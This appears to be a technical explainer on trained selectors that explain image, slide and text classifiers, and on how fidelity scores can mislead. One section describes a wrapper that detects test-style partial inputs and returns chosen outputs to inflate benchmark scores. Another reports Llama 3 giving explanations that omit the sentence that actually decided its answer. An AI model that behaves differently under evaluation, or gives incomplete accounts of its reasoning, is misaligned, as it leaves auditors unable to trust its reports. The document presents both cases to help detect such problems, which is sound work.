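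One solution is to replace the choice with a *gate* between 0 and 1. The *Gumbel-sigmoid* gate is

z_i = σ( (a_i + ln ε_i − ln(1 − ε_i)) / T )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, ε_i is a random number between 0 and 1, and T is a setting called the temperature. Take a tile with a score of 1:

| Random draw ε | Gate at T = 1 | Gate at T = 0.5 | Gate at T = 0.1 |
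|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A low temperature pushes gates toward 0 or 1. At any temperature, this tile's gate is above 0.5 in 73% of draws, so training covers the slide both with and without the tile. A small increase in the score raises the gate a little, which gives the network a gradient to learn from.

The other common solution is *straight-through top-K*. The model runs with hard gates, m_i = 1 for the K highest scores and 0 for the rest, but training computes gradients as if each gate were σ(a_i). Suppose K is 2 and four tiles score 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and −2. The model runs on only the first two tiles, but the third still gets a gradient, so its score can overtake the second's in the next round.

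Both *ReaMIL* and FOCI, the selector in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, then run the classifier on three views of each training slide. The *full view* contains every tile. The *kept view* multiplies each tile's features by its gate, and the *dropped view* multiplies them by one minus the gate.

A tile with a gate of 0 therefore stays in the bag as a row of zeros, so training removes tiles by replacing them with a fixed value. FOCI's evaluation instead deletes the unselected tiles. The selector can thus train on 32 tiles plus 992 rows of zeros but be tested on 32 tiles alone. The paper acknowledges that zeroing and deleting tiles aren't equivalent for every model.

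### ReaMIL's loss, term by term

Jung and colleagues combine five terms in *ReaMIL*. Here, p_full, p_keep and p_drop are the probabilities the model assigns to the true class on the full, keep and drop views.

- **Classification:** −ln p_full, the ordinary loss for training a classifier.
- **Sufficiency:** −ln p_keep + max(τ − p_keep, 0). The second part is a *hinge*, a penalty that applies only while p_keep is below the target τ.
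- **Exclusion:** max(p_drop − β, 0), which penalizes the model if the leftover tiles still support the true class by more than β.
- **Contiguity:** the average squared distance of the selected tiles from their common center, weighted by their gates.
- **Budget:** the average gate over all tiles.

Suppose τ is 0.90, β is 0.20, and the selector fully keeps 60 of 6,000 tiles. The model gives the true class a probability of 0.70 on the kept view and 0.60 on the dropped view. The sufficiency term is then 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, the exclusion term is 0.40, and the budget term is 0.01.

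The weights determine how many extra tiles a given increase in p_keep can offset. Raising p_keep from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the sufficiency term by 0.054. If the sufficiency and budget terms both have a weight of 1, this reduction offsets the penalty for up to 324 extra tiles. If the budget term's weight is 10, it offsets the penalty for only 32.

No term in the loss compares the prediction from the kept tiles with the prediction from the full slide. If the full slide also gives the true class 0.70, the kept tiles in this example reproduce the prediction exactly, but the sufficiency term is still 0.56. Raising p_keep to 0.99 would lower the term to 0.01 but create a fidelity error of 0.29. The loss trains both predictions toward the correct label, so they agree well only where the model is confident and right. A selector meant for fidelity should have a term that measures the distance between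 the two predictions, such as total variation.

When a slide has two separate tumor areas, the contiguity term also favors explanations that show only one, because tiles from both lie far from their common center. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* gives the term a very low weight and describes it as an aid to stable training, not as a claim that diagnostic tissue has to be in one place.

### A perfect gap from keeping almost everything

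Jung and colleagues first trained a transformer classifier in the usual way, then attached the selector and continued training both with the combined loss. AUROC on the full slides rose from 0.969 to 0.983 for lung, from 0.897 to 0.904 for breast and from 0.985 to 0.989 for prostate. The lung gain is more than twice the variation between training runs, but the breast gain is well within that variation. On the lung slides, an average of about 8.2 tiles was enough to reach a probability of 0.90.

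The selector may not have caused the improvement. The combined model trained for longer than the baseline, and the paper reports no baseline that simply continued training for the same time. The paper's own ablation, which removes one loss term at a time on the lung slides, also argues against small subsets as the cause:

| Version | AUROC | Drop from keeping only the selection | True class on dropped view | Average gate |
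|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.984 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.2% |
| Without sufficiency | 0.981 | 0.039 | 0.167 | 84.7% |
| Without exclusion | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.414 | 92.3% |
| Without contiguity | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 89.1% |

The versions that keep most of the slide have practically the same AUROC as the one that keeps 0.2%.

The table also shows how subset size can distort a fidelity score. Without the exclusion term, the selector keeps 92.3% of the evidence, so the prediction could hardly change, and the drop is 0.000. The complete method has the worst score in the column, 0.119, but is the only version that is meaningfully selective. Jung and colleagues point this out. Any fidelity score for a trained selector therefore needs the subset's size next to it.

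Removing the exclusion term increased the average gate from 0.2% to 92.3%, so the selector kept nearly everything. This is hard to explain, because exclusion should push toward larger subsets. Keeping more tiles is the surest way to remove evidence from the dropped view. Removing the contiguity term, which has little to do with size, had nearly the same effect. Perhaps training tends to settle on keeping either almost all tiles or almost none, and small changes to the loss decide which. If so, we can learn little from the ablation about what each term contributes.

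The 0.000 on the dropped view is also strange, because there are only two classes and a model with no evidence either way should give each about 0.50. A probability near zero for the true class means that the model is almost certain of the wrong subtype, on both kinds of slide. Reversing its answers on the dropped view would give the right subtype nearly every time, so the leftover tiles, or the pattern of gates, must still contain information that distinguishes the subtypes. Jung and colleagues instead take the 0.000 as confirmation that the leftover tiles don't predict the true class.

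The exclusion term encourages this. When β is below 0.5, it penalizes an undecided model but not one that is confidently wrong. For two balanced classes, penalizing the distance from 0.50 would better train the selector to leave only uninformative tiles.

### Freezing the classifier

FOCI uses nearly the same loss but trains only the selector, a two-layer network with about 130,000 parameters, less than 1% of the full TransMIL pipeline. The classifier stays fixed, so its prediction on the full bag can't change. The researchers confirmed that AUROC stayed the same to four decimal places for all seven models on all three datasets.

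Since the model is fixed, the selector can only improve by choosing better tiles. These are the results for TransMIL on lung slides with different selectors, at a confidence threshold of 0.90:

| Selector | Tiles needed | Slides that reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own ranking | 7.3 | 91.7% |
| Selector without any of the selection losses | 7.6 | 93.8% |
| FOCI with Gumbel-sigmoid gates | 8.0 | 87.1% |
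| FOCI with straight-through top-32 | 3.2 | 90.1% |

With soft gates, FOCI does slightly worse than having no trained selector. According to the paper, this is because soft gates train the selector on a mixture of partly included tiles, while the test uses whole tiles. The straight-through version trains on exactly 32 whole tiles, and it needs less than half as many tiles as the model's own ranking does.

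The selector in the second row gets no training signal, because the classification loss can't affect it when the model is frozen. Its ranking is presumably close to arbitrary, yet it reaches the threshold on more slides than any other. This fits the earlier finding that random tiles do well on lung slides.

It also makes FOCI's ablation hard to interpret. Without the exclusion term, only 30% of slides reach 0.90, and without the contiguity term, only 20% do, although that term's weight is only 0.01. The selector does well with all of the losses or with none, but much worse when any single one is missing. This looks more like unstable training than like three terms each being essential. The variation between runs in these ablations, 14 to 22 percentage points, also suggests instability.

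With the classifier frozen, deleting FOCI's top 32 tiles lowers the true class's probability by only 0.013 on average, and deleting the top 256 lowers it by 0.046. The slides contain plenty of other evidence that the frozen model uses. In *ReaMIL*, which uses the same type of classifier, tile features and collection of lung slides, removing 0.2% of the evidence lowers the probability to zero. This is probably because joint training led ReaMIL's classifier to stop using evidence outside the selection. The two removal rules also differ, and FOCI works from a shortlist of at most 1,024 tiles, but neither seems able to explain such a large difference.

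### Why joint training failed in one paper and worked in another

The FOCI researchers froze the classifier partly because of a pilot run on the lung slides. When they trained TransMIL together with the selector, validation AUROC fell by more than 15 percentage points within two epochs (passes through the training data). The paper concludes that joint training conflicts with classification. But AUROC rose in *ReaMIL*, which shares three authors with the FOCI paper and jointly trained the same kind of model on the same kind of slides.

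The classification term could account for the difference. ReaMIL's loss includes −ln p_full, which directly penalizes poor predictions on full slides. FOCI's selector loss omits this term because it would have no effect on a frozen model. If the pilot run unfroze the classifier but kept the selector's loss, nothing in that loss penalized poor predictions on full slides. The paper doesn't say whether the pilot run's loss included the term.

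Timing may also explain the difference, since a model could get worse at first, while it adapts to partial slides, and recover later. The pilot result covers the first two epochs, while *ReaMIL* reports only the finished model. The training settings might matter too. FOCI trains its selector at five times the base learning rate and with strong weight decay, which steadily pulls all parameters toward zero. These settings may be fine for a small new network but could quickly damage a trained classifier with 13.5 million parameters. The paper doesn't say which settings the pilot used.

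*ReaMIL*'s results on three datasets, with three training runs each, show that joint training doesn't always reduce AUROC. The pilot was a single run, so it shows only that joint training can fail badly. An experiment that trained jointly with and without the classification term, kept everything else equal, and recorded AUROC after every epoch would identify the cause, but nobody has published one.

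### Sufficient subset training

Bassan, Eliav and Gur build the selector into the classifier itself. In *sufficient subset training* (SST), one network gives both a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each input. Inputs that get at least 0.5 form the subset S. The network then runs a second time, with only S intact, and training minimizes

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is the ordinary classification loss. L_faith is −ln of the probability that the second run gives to the class predicted in the first. L_card is the sum of the numbers assigned to the inputs, so ξ (xi) controls how strongly larger subsets are penalized. λ was set to 1, and only ξ was tuned.

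L_faith improves on ReaMIL's sufficiency term by using the model's own prediction instead of the true label, but it still rewards subsets that give the predicted class a higher probability than the full input does. If the full input gives that class a probability of 0.60, a subset that also gives 0.60 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The reported "faithfulness" is class agreement, so it wouldn't reveal the difference in probability.

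The inputs outside S still need values in the second run. *Baseline masking* sets them to a fixed value and *probabilistic masking* draws them at random, both as described earlier. *Robust masking* starts from values near the originals and repeatedly adjusts them, within a set distance, in the direction that most damages the prediction.

Each row below describes a separately trained model, tested with its own masking scheme. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between that model and an ordinary model, in percentage points.

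| Data | Masking | Inputs kept | Class unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | robust | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| MNIST | probabilistic | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | baseline | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | robust | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | robust | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | baseline | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
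| IMDB | probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | baseline | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | probabilistic | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The small subsets found under robust masking are less impressive because the attack can change each unselected pixel by at most 0.12, which leaves most of the picture recognizable. A model that withstands such small changes needs hardly any pixels held fixed, and training against the attack helps a model withstand them. On ImageNet, holding 0.46% of pixels fixed is enough to protect a prediction against these changes, but nobody tested whether those pixels are enough when the rest of the photograph is removed.

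On MNIST, probabilistic masking keeps 0.65% of an image's 784 pixels, or about five. Those five pixels, surrounded by random noise, preserve the class 99.1% of the time. It is hard to believe that five pixels of ordinary handwriting could do this. The selector and classifier were trained together, so the positions of the pixels could encode the class, a form of leakage that the next section discusses.

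The removal rule also greatly affects the scores of other methods. The subsets that SIS found for an ordinary MNIST model preserved the class in 98.1% of cases under the robust test, 90.7% with random values and 46.1% with black pixels.

### Turning the dial between size and faithfulness

Bassan and colleagues varied ξ on MNIST with baseline masking. At high ξ, the subsets were small and often failed to preserve the class. Lowering ξ made them larger and more faithful. As ξ approached zero, their size leveled off at 50% of the pixels rather than growing to include the whole image.

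They believe this results from the random initialization. Before training, about half of the network's outputs are above the cutoff of 0.5. Half the pixels of a digit are usually enough to recognize it, so L_faith is already low. Without a penalty on size, nothing pushes the outputs to change, and the selector keeps the arbitrary half it started with.

This casts doubt on two of the text results. With probabilistic masking, the subsets contain 49.7% of the words on IMDB and 53.7% on SNLI, both close to that default. The selectors may have learned very little, and the classifiers may have learned to predict with half of the words missing. Testing the same models on a random half of the words would show whether the selectors' choices matter.

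A follow-up shows the three-way trade with accuracy included. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, applied the method to networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as the handling of a support ticket. They first chose the best setting from a wide range of ξ, then repeated the choice with only the two smallest values allowed. The arrows show the change from the wide range to the small values:

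| Event log | Sufficient explanations | Values kept | Accuracy | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk | 41% → 74% | 16 → 23 | 0.799 → 0.730 | 0.669 |
| BPI13in (IT incidents) | 48% → 61% | 125 → 164 | 0.709 → 0.689 | 0.692 |
| BPI17o (loan offers) | 67% → 81% | 6.2 → 7.7 | 0.718 → 0.714 | 0.755 |

On a fourth log, the best setting was the same in both searches. Reducing the penalty on subset size raised the share of sufficient explanations in every case, but accuracy fell, by 7 points on Helpdesk and slightly elsewhere. It isn't obvious why allowing larger subsets would lower accuracy. One possible reason is that the second search covered fewer settings.

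The Helpdesk models still look much better than the ordinary one, but some of their 13-point advantage probably comes from tuning. The researchers tried five learning rates for the self-explaining network, while the ordinary one seems to have been trained with a single rate from an earlier study.

### Soft gates and hard subsets

FOCI's trouble with soft gates is a lack of what *GCE-MIL* calls *recoverability*. Li and Su require this property in addition to sufficiency and necessity. It means that |f(X_π) − f(X_S)| should be small, where X_π is the slide with every tile weighted by its soft gate π, and X_S contains only the tiles whose gates reach a cutoff.

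Recoverability matters because a selector can do well in training with a soft selection that users never see. For example, a model might average tile scores over a slide where 10 tiles score 0.90 and 100 score 0.30, giving a full prediction of 0.35. The selector gives the first group gates of 0.9 and the second group gates of 0.4. The weighted average is 0.41, only 0.06 too high, because the 100 tiles with low gates still contribute to it. A cutoff of 0.5 removes those tiles, and the remaining 10 give a prediction of 0.90, an error of 0.55.

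Li and Su reduce this gap in several ways. They lower the temperature during training, which pushes gates toward 0 and 1. The loss adds a penalty when the average gate exceeds 5%. It also ties the gates to eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" and "mitotic activity". A pathology model that handles both images and text compares each tile with these descriptions. After applying the cutoff, the method adds tiles until the selection covers the descriptions well enough.

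Coverage of a description m is

v_m = 1 − Π_i (1 − π_i · r_im)

where r_im is how well tile i matches it. Two fully selected tiles with matches of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A third with a match of 0.5 raises coverage only to 0.90, so the method favors tiles that show something new.

On BRACS, the breast lesion dataset, a simple selector had a gap of 0.055 between soft and hard predictions. Penalizing size reduced the gap to 0.011, and the complete method reduced it to 0.004. Among the other gates Li and Su tried, hard top-k had the largest gap, 0.031, compared with 0.017 for Gumbel-sigmoid. In FOCI, however, the hard version was clearly better. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and Su measured the gap between two predictions of a jointly trained model, while the measure in the FOCI experiment was the number of tiles a frozen model needs to reach 0.90.

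Like ReaMIL, GCE-MIL trains the selector and classifier together. Macro-F1 rose by 0.024 on average, with the largest gains on BRACS, where ABMIL went from 0.634 to 0.703. Models that were already accurate gained less. On the lung slides, several models didn't improve at all.

It is less clear how sufficient the selected tiles are. The paper reports two Macro-F1 scores for the same selected 5% of BRACS tiles and doesn't reconcile them. The budget comparison described earlier gave 0.659, well below the full-slide score, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.748, which would mean that nothing is lost by using only those tiles. The training loss also has no term for the distance between the subset and full-slide predictions, so any sufficiency has to come indirectly from the other terms.

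### Explaining a model or changing it

Fidelity scores can be useful whether the classifier is frozen or trained jointly with the selector, but the same score means different things in the two cases. It describes an existing model if the classifier is frozen, while after joint training it describes a new model that has learned to work well with its own explanations.

One has to run the original classifier on the selected tiles to find out whether they explain its predictions. As with a stand-in model, a low error for the new classifier doesn't show that they do.

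Li and Su's comparison with attention shows how the effect of better selection can be confused with the effect of a changed classifier. With about 5% of the tiles selected in each case, removing GCE-MIL's selection from BRACS slides lowers Macro-F1 by 0.412, while removing the tiles with the most attention lowers it by 0.151. Li and Su attribute the larger drop to better selection, but joint training also changed the classifier, possibly by making it rely on fewer tiles. Their count of separate sufficient sets on BRACS showed that an ordinary model often doesn't depend on any one small selection. Running the original classifier on GCE-MIL's selection would separate the two effects.

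Joint training has an advantage because the classifier is trained on partial inputs, so a subset is less unfamiliar to it than eight tiles are to a model trained only on full slides. A selector for a frozen model might exploit the model's erratic predictions on tiny bags and find tiles that produce high confidence without good evidence. But training on partial inputs can also improve predictions from random subsets, so a jointly trained selector has to beat random subsets on its own classifier, not the original one.

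Making a model depend on a handful of tiles may also make it less robust. If a fold in the tissue or a blurred scan spoils those tiles, an ordinary model can still use the rest of the slide, but ReaMIL's results on the dropped view suggest that its classifier might confidently predict the wrong subtype.

For a frozen model, the fidelity error, the subset size and a random control are enough to judge the selector. A model trained jointly with the selector also needs a comparison with the model it replaces: accuracy before and after, a baseline trained for equally long, and the average absolute difference between the old and new predictions on full inputs. If that difference is large, the jointly trained model is a new classifier that needs its own validation, even if its explanations are good.

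## When a good score misleads

A selector can get a near-perfect fidelity score with inputs that contain no evidence. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 are black in every photograph in a set of cats and dogs. A trained selector identifies the animal from the full photograph, then keeps only pixel 1 for "cat" or pixel 2 for "dog". A second network, trained together with the selector, receives only that pixel and soon learns that position 1 means "cat" and position 2 means "dog". It classifies every photograph correctly, even though the pixel it receives is black for both animals.

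### Leakage through the choice of inputs

Here the selector's choice of pixel encodes the answer. It could encode a probability in the same way. With 100 black pixels, one for each hundredth of the scale from 0 to 1, the second network could recover every full-input prediction to within 0.005, and the MAE would look excellent.

Jethani and colleagues prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a common training objective rewards such codes. The objective trains a selector and a predictor together and penalizes the number of inputs kept. If the full set of inputs determines the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution keeps at most one input per case.

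They also found codes in practice. On MNIST, the handwritten digits, a model that sees all the pixels is right 97.8% of the time. Four trained selectors came close, but most did much worse when EVAL-X, the stand-in trained on random subsets, made the predictions from the same pixels:

| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
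| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X kept one pixel per image. EVAL-X never trained on L2X's choices, so it couldn't learn the code, and its accuracy on those pixels was close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a drop in accuracy doesn't always prove that there is a code. INVASE kept nearly the same pixels for every digit, so its choice of pixels could reveal little about which digit was shown, and part of its drop may be EVAL-X's own error.

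Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor only on random subsets, while its selector learns to keep the few inputs from which that predictor does best. Since the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, it can't learn to treat a black pixel in position 1 as a code for a particular label. Two radiologists compared the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, ranking them by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57.

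This kind of code works only if the predictor has learned it, so the danger is greatest with joint training or retraining. A frozen slide classifier has had no chance to learn one. The five-pixel explanations of digits from sufficient subset training are more likely to contain such a code, since there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five of 784 pixels, far more than a code for ten digits requires.

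### Leaving out the input that decides

A selector can also leak while keeping real evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan the relevant evidence, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more relevant. A selector that shows the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others has used the troponin level without showing it. On three synthetic datasets where one input similarly determines which others matter, the jointly trained selectors kept that input in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always kept it.

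Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both kinds of leakage. A selector *encodes* if, for some of its selections S,

P(label | values in S, and the selector chose S) ≠ P(label | values in S)

In the cats and dogs example, a black pixel in position 1 leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.5, but knowing that the selector chose this pixel raises it to 1. A selector that always keeps the same inputs can't encode information in its choice, because the choice is the same in every case.

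Their own test case uses three fair coins, a, b and c. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is heads, and matches b 90% of the time when c is tails. The selector keeps a when c is heads and b when c is tails, and never keeps c. Suppose it shows that a is heads. From this value alone, the probability that the label is heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, because c is equally likely to be heads or tails. But anyone who knows how the selector works can infer from its choice of a that c is heads, which raises the probability to 0.90.

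This kind of leakage is easy to miss. An ideal evaluator given only the kept coin assigns probability 0.70 to the side that coin shows. That side is correct 90% of the time, the same accuracy as with all three coins. Accuracy therefore doesn't reveal the leakage, but the evaluator's probability differs from the full-input probability by 0.20 on average. This selector even gets the best possible score on ROAR, the retraining test, because the two coins left after removal carry no information about the label.

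EVAL-X does better when it scores probabilities by their logarithm. These are the values an ideal evaluator would give:

| Coins kept | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that matters | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that matters | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Higher is better. The best selection doesn't leak, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is true of EVAL-X in general. But if the explanation may contain only one coin, EVAL-X prefers the leaking selector to the one that always shows c. STRIPE-X, their alternative, subtracts a penalty:

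STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

φ is the average mutual information between the label and the selector's choice given the kept values, and it is zero only if the selector doesn't encode. In the example φ is 0.10, and with their setting of α = 20 the penalty is 2.04. With two equally common classes, a score below −0.69 is a sign of encoding, since an explanation that doesn't encode can do no worse than guessing.

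STRIPE-X seems more useful for flagging suspect explanations than for ranking them. It ranks "always c", which is not misleading but is useless on its own, above a coin that does carry information. It also depends on several learned models, and α multiplies any error in φ by 20. As with EVAL-X, the model's own predictions can replace the true labels.

REAL-X fails this stricter test when it can select only one input. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches: two plain colored ones and two animal photographs. The color determined which photograph set the label. REAL-X always selected the photograph that set the label and never the color. A tight size limit can therefore cause leakage even when the predictor is trained independently.

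Explanations by Llama 3, a language model, showed the same pattern. Each review described a day with one adjective and a movie with another, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. The prompt asked for the sentiment and all the words that determined it. On over 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

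### Explanations computed for one class

Most popular attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME, explain the score of one chosen class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues show that explaining one class can also leak it, because inputs that count against the class get low attribution scores and are left out of the subset. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to the hospital, and the discharge note says the patient "denies chest pain". If the subset leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

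If the chosen class is the true label, the subset can predict the label better than the full input does, even on average. This can't happen if the method uses only the input. Choosing the model's predicted class therefore prevents leakage of the true label, but the subset can still make that class look more certain than it is.

The misleading note gets a good signed sufficiency score, but its absolute fidelity error of 0.25 shows the mismatch. Jethani and colleagues recommend methods such as REAL-X or SHAP-KL (a version of SHAP based on KL divergence), which keep the whole distribution over the classes close to the one predicted from the full input. These methods penalize a subset for overshooting the original prediction as well as for falling short of it.

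### A model that recognizes the test

All the failures so far come from the selector. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, left the selector alone and changed the model. They raised its *ERASER* scores while keeping its predictions on ordinary text, and nearly all its explanations, the same:

1. Make three versions of each training text: the full text, the selected words alone, and the text without them.
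2. Train a detector to recognize the version and, for the two partial versions, which class the model had predicted. With two classes there are five cases to tell apart.
3. Put the detector in front of the model. Full texts go to the original model as before. For selected words alone, return a probability of 1 for the predicted class. For the remainder, return 0.

Suppose the original model gives 0.70 on a full review, 0.80 on the selected words and 0.40 on the rest. The sufficiency score is then −0.10 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.30. With the wrapper, they become −0.30 and 0.70, the best possible values when the full-input prediction is 0.70.

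On BoolQ, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.09 to 0.73 and improved their sufficiency from −0.08 to −0.26. On MultiRC, it raised the comprehensiveness of *randomly* chosen words from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best real method scored 0.31 without a wrapper. Two of the results for movie reviews contradict each other. Hsia and colleagues report 100% confidence on the selected words, but their sufficiency score for attention implies that confidence was lower on those words than on the full text.

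The trick works because both scores depend on the model's outputs for partial texts, which ordinary users never give it. A developer can choose those outputs freely without changing any prediction on full texts. Using absolute error makes the trick harder but doesn't prevent it. If all full-text predictions for a class lie between 0.90 and 1, a wrapper that returns 0.95 for every partial text has an error of at most 0.05.

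An auditor testing a supplier's model should worry about a deliberate wrapper, though a researcher comparing selectors on a fixed model needn't. A similar problem can arise by accident when a classifier trains on partial inputs. ReaMIL's near-certain prediction of the wrong subtype from the dropped tiles may be an example.

Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss partial inputs that look like real ones. An auditor can therefore fill the gaps with plausible words, or use a removal rule that the supplier doesn't know in advance.

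They also beat EVAL-X on movie reviews, in two ways. One selector takes the predicted class and lists the review's words that are most typical of that class in the training data. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model on full reviews, and longer lists closed the gap. These words do carry information about the label, so a high EVAL-X score is in a sense correct. But the selector would list exactly the same words for any two models that predict the same label for a review, however differently they reached it.

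The other selector searches for words that make EVAL-X return the desired class. With access to EVAL-X, one word is enough. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and combined their votes, and explanations of 50 or more words passed. An evaluator therefore offers limited protection against a selector designed to beat it if anyone can rebuild the evaluator.

### Sufficient subsets that look like noise

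Even when nobody is cheating, a subset can score well and make no sense. In their 2020 study of image classifiers, Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% for 90% confidence. Its subset for a pizza lay mostly on the plate and the table, its subset for a panda included bamboo, and its subset for a traffic light was sky.

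One possibility is that the explanation is at fault. A search through many mostly blank images may find ones that trigger a strange response. The poor transfer of subsets between networks fits this reading, and so does the behavior on random pixels. The original networks are at chance on a random 5% of pixels, but networks trained on random pixels get about half of the images right, so the pixels contain information that the original networks can't use in this form.

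Carter and colleagues favor the other reading, that the explanation is right and the model is at fault. To test it, they trained new networks on nothing but the selected pixels:

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. But the experiment is open to leakage. The search used the original network's prediction to choose each image's pixels, so the pixels' positions may reveal that prediction, and the new networks could have learned it from them. A classifier trained on the positions alone would help show how much of the 95% depends on the pixels' colors.

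They also found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, which is harder to explain away. This is surprising because the networks were less confident on the misclassified images. Subset size therefore predicts something about mistakes on ordinary images, even though it is measured on blanked ones. Training with randomly dropped pixels made the subsets larger. It also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by one point.

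The model does seem to be at fault, at least in part, especially in cases like the bamboo, which often appears in photographs of pandas. The positions of the selected pixels are less reliable evidence. For ResNet20, the subsets clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the search broke ties. Pasting the selected pixels into other photographs would be a more direct test. If the prediction stays the same, the model relies on those pixels in realistic images too. If it changes to match the new background, the original result probably depended on blanking out the other pixels.

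### When the criteria disagree

Even when the selector and model are both sound, a subset can do well on one criterion and badly on another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and *infidelity* can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how well attribution scores predict the change in output when inputs change.

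The proof is a small example with four inputs and explanations that select two of them. Rescaled to probabilities, the full input gives 1.00:

| Inputs selected | Probability from these alone | Probability without them | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

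Inputs 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, while inputs 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. The explanation that ranks inputs 1 and 2 highest scores best on infidelity, because the scores it gives the inputs exactly match the drops in output from removing each one by itself (0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05). Adding an input never lowers the output of the model in this example. But none of the three pairs is close to sufficient, and the proof doesn't establish how often good explanations switch rank between metrics.

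In practice, explanation methods sometimes rank differently on necessity and sufficiency. In Hsia and colleagues' results for MultiRC without the wrapper, removing the top 10% of words lowers the model's confidence by 0.31 with LIME and 0.28 with attention, so LIME is slightly better on necessity. Keeping only those words lowers confidence by 0.23 with LIME and 0.16 with attention, so attention is better on sufficiency. Such disagreements are likely when evidence is redundant, as with the lung slides, where a few tiles were enough to reproduce the prediction but deleting hundreds barely changed it.

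Some pathology studies combine the two directions. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) remove a slide's tiles one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measure the area between the two prediction curves. A random ranking provides a built-in control, scoring about zero because both removal orders are then random. Across ten datasets, attention maps did poorly in almost all cases. But the score can't separate sufficiency from necessity. Suppose the area under the curve is 0.90 for one method when the least relevant tiles are removed first and 0.60 when the most relevant are, while another method's areas are 0.70 and 0.40. Both methods score 0.30, although the first is better at finding sufficient tiles and the second at finding necessary ones.

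*Navigating Disagreement* argues that no criterion is correct in general, because highlighting a subset could mean either that these inputs are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. The paper's main case is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments alone add 3, and recent credit inquiries alone add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the credit-use entry would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the factors named.

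Sufficiency is the right criterion for the claim that a few inputs are enough, but someone who wants to know what to change needs a measure of necessity.

### Five checks

These checks detect most of the failures above. The checks that use random subsets, the remainder or a second removal rule usually need only extra model runs, while the other two require training a new model.

| Check | How to run it | What should lower trust |
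|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of equal size | Draw several per case and use the same model and removal rule | The random subsets reproduce the prediction about as well as the selected ones |
| Dropped remainder | Run the model on everything except the selected inputs | The prediction hardly moves, or it swings to near-certainty for another class |
| Classifier given only the mask | Train it to predict the model's class from which inputs the selector kept, without their values | It clearly beats always guessing the most common class |
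| Second removal rule | Replace a fixed value with plausible values, for example | The fidelity error rises sharply, or another selector takes the lead |
| Independent evaluator | Train it on random subsets to predict f(x), without using the selector's choices | Its prediction from the selected inputs is far from f(x), though it does well on other subsets of that size |

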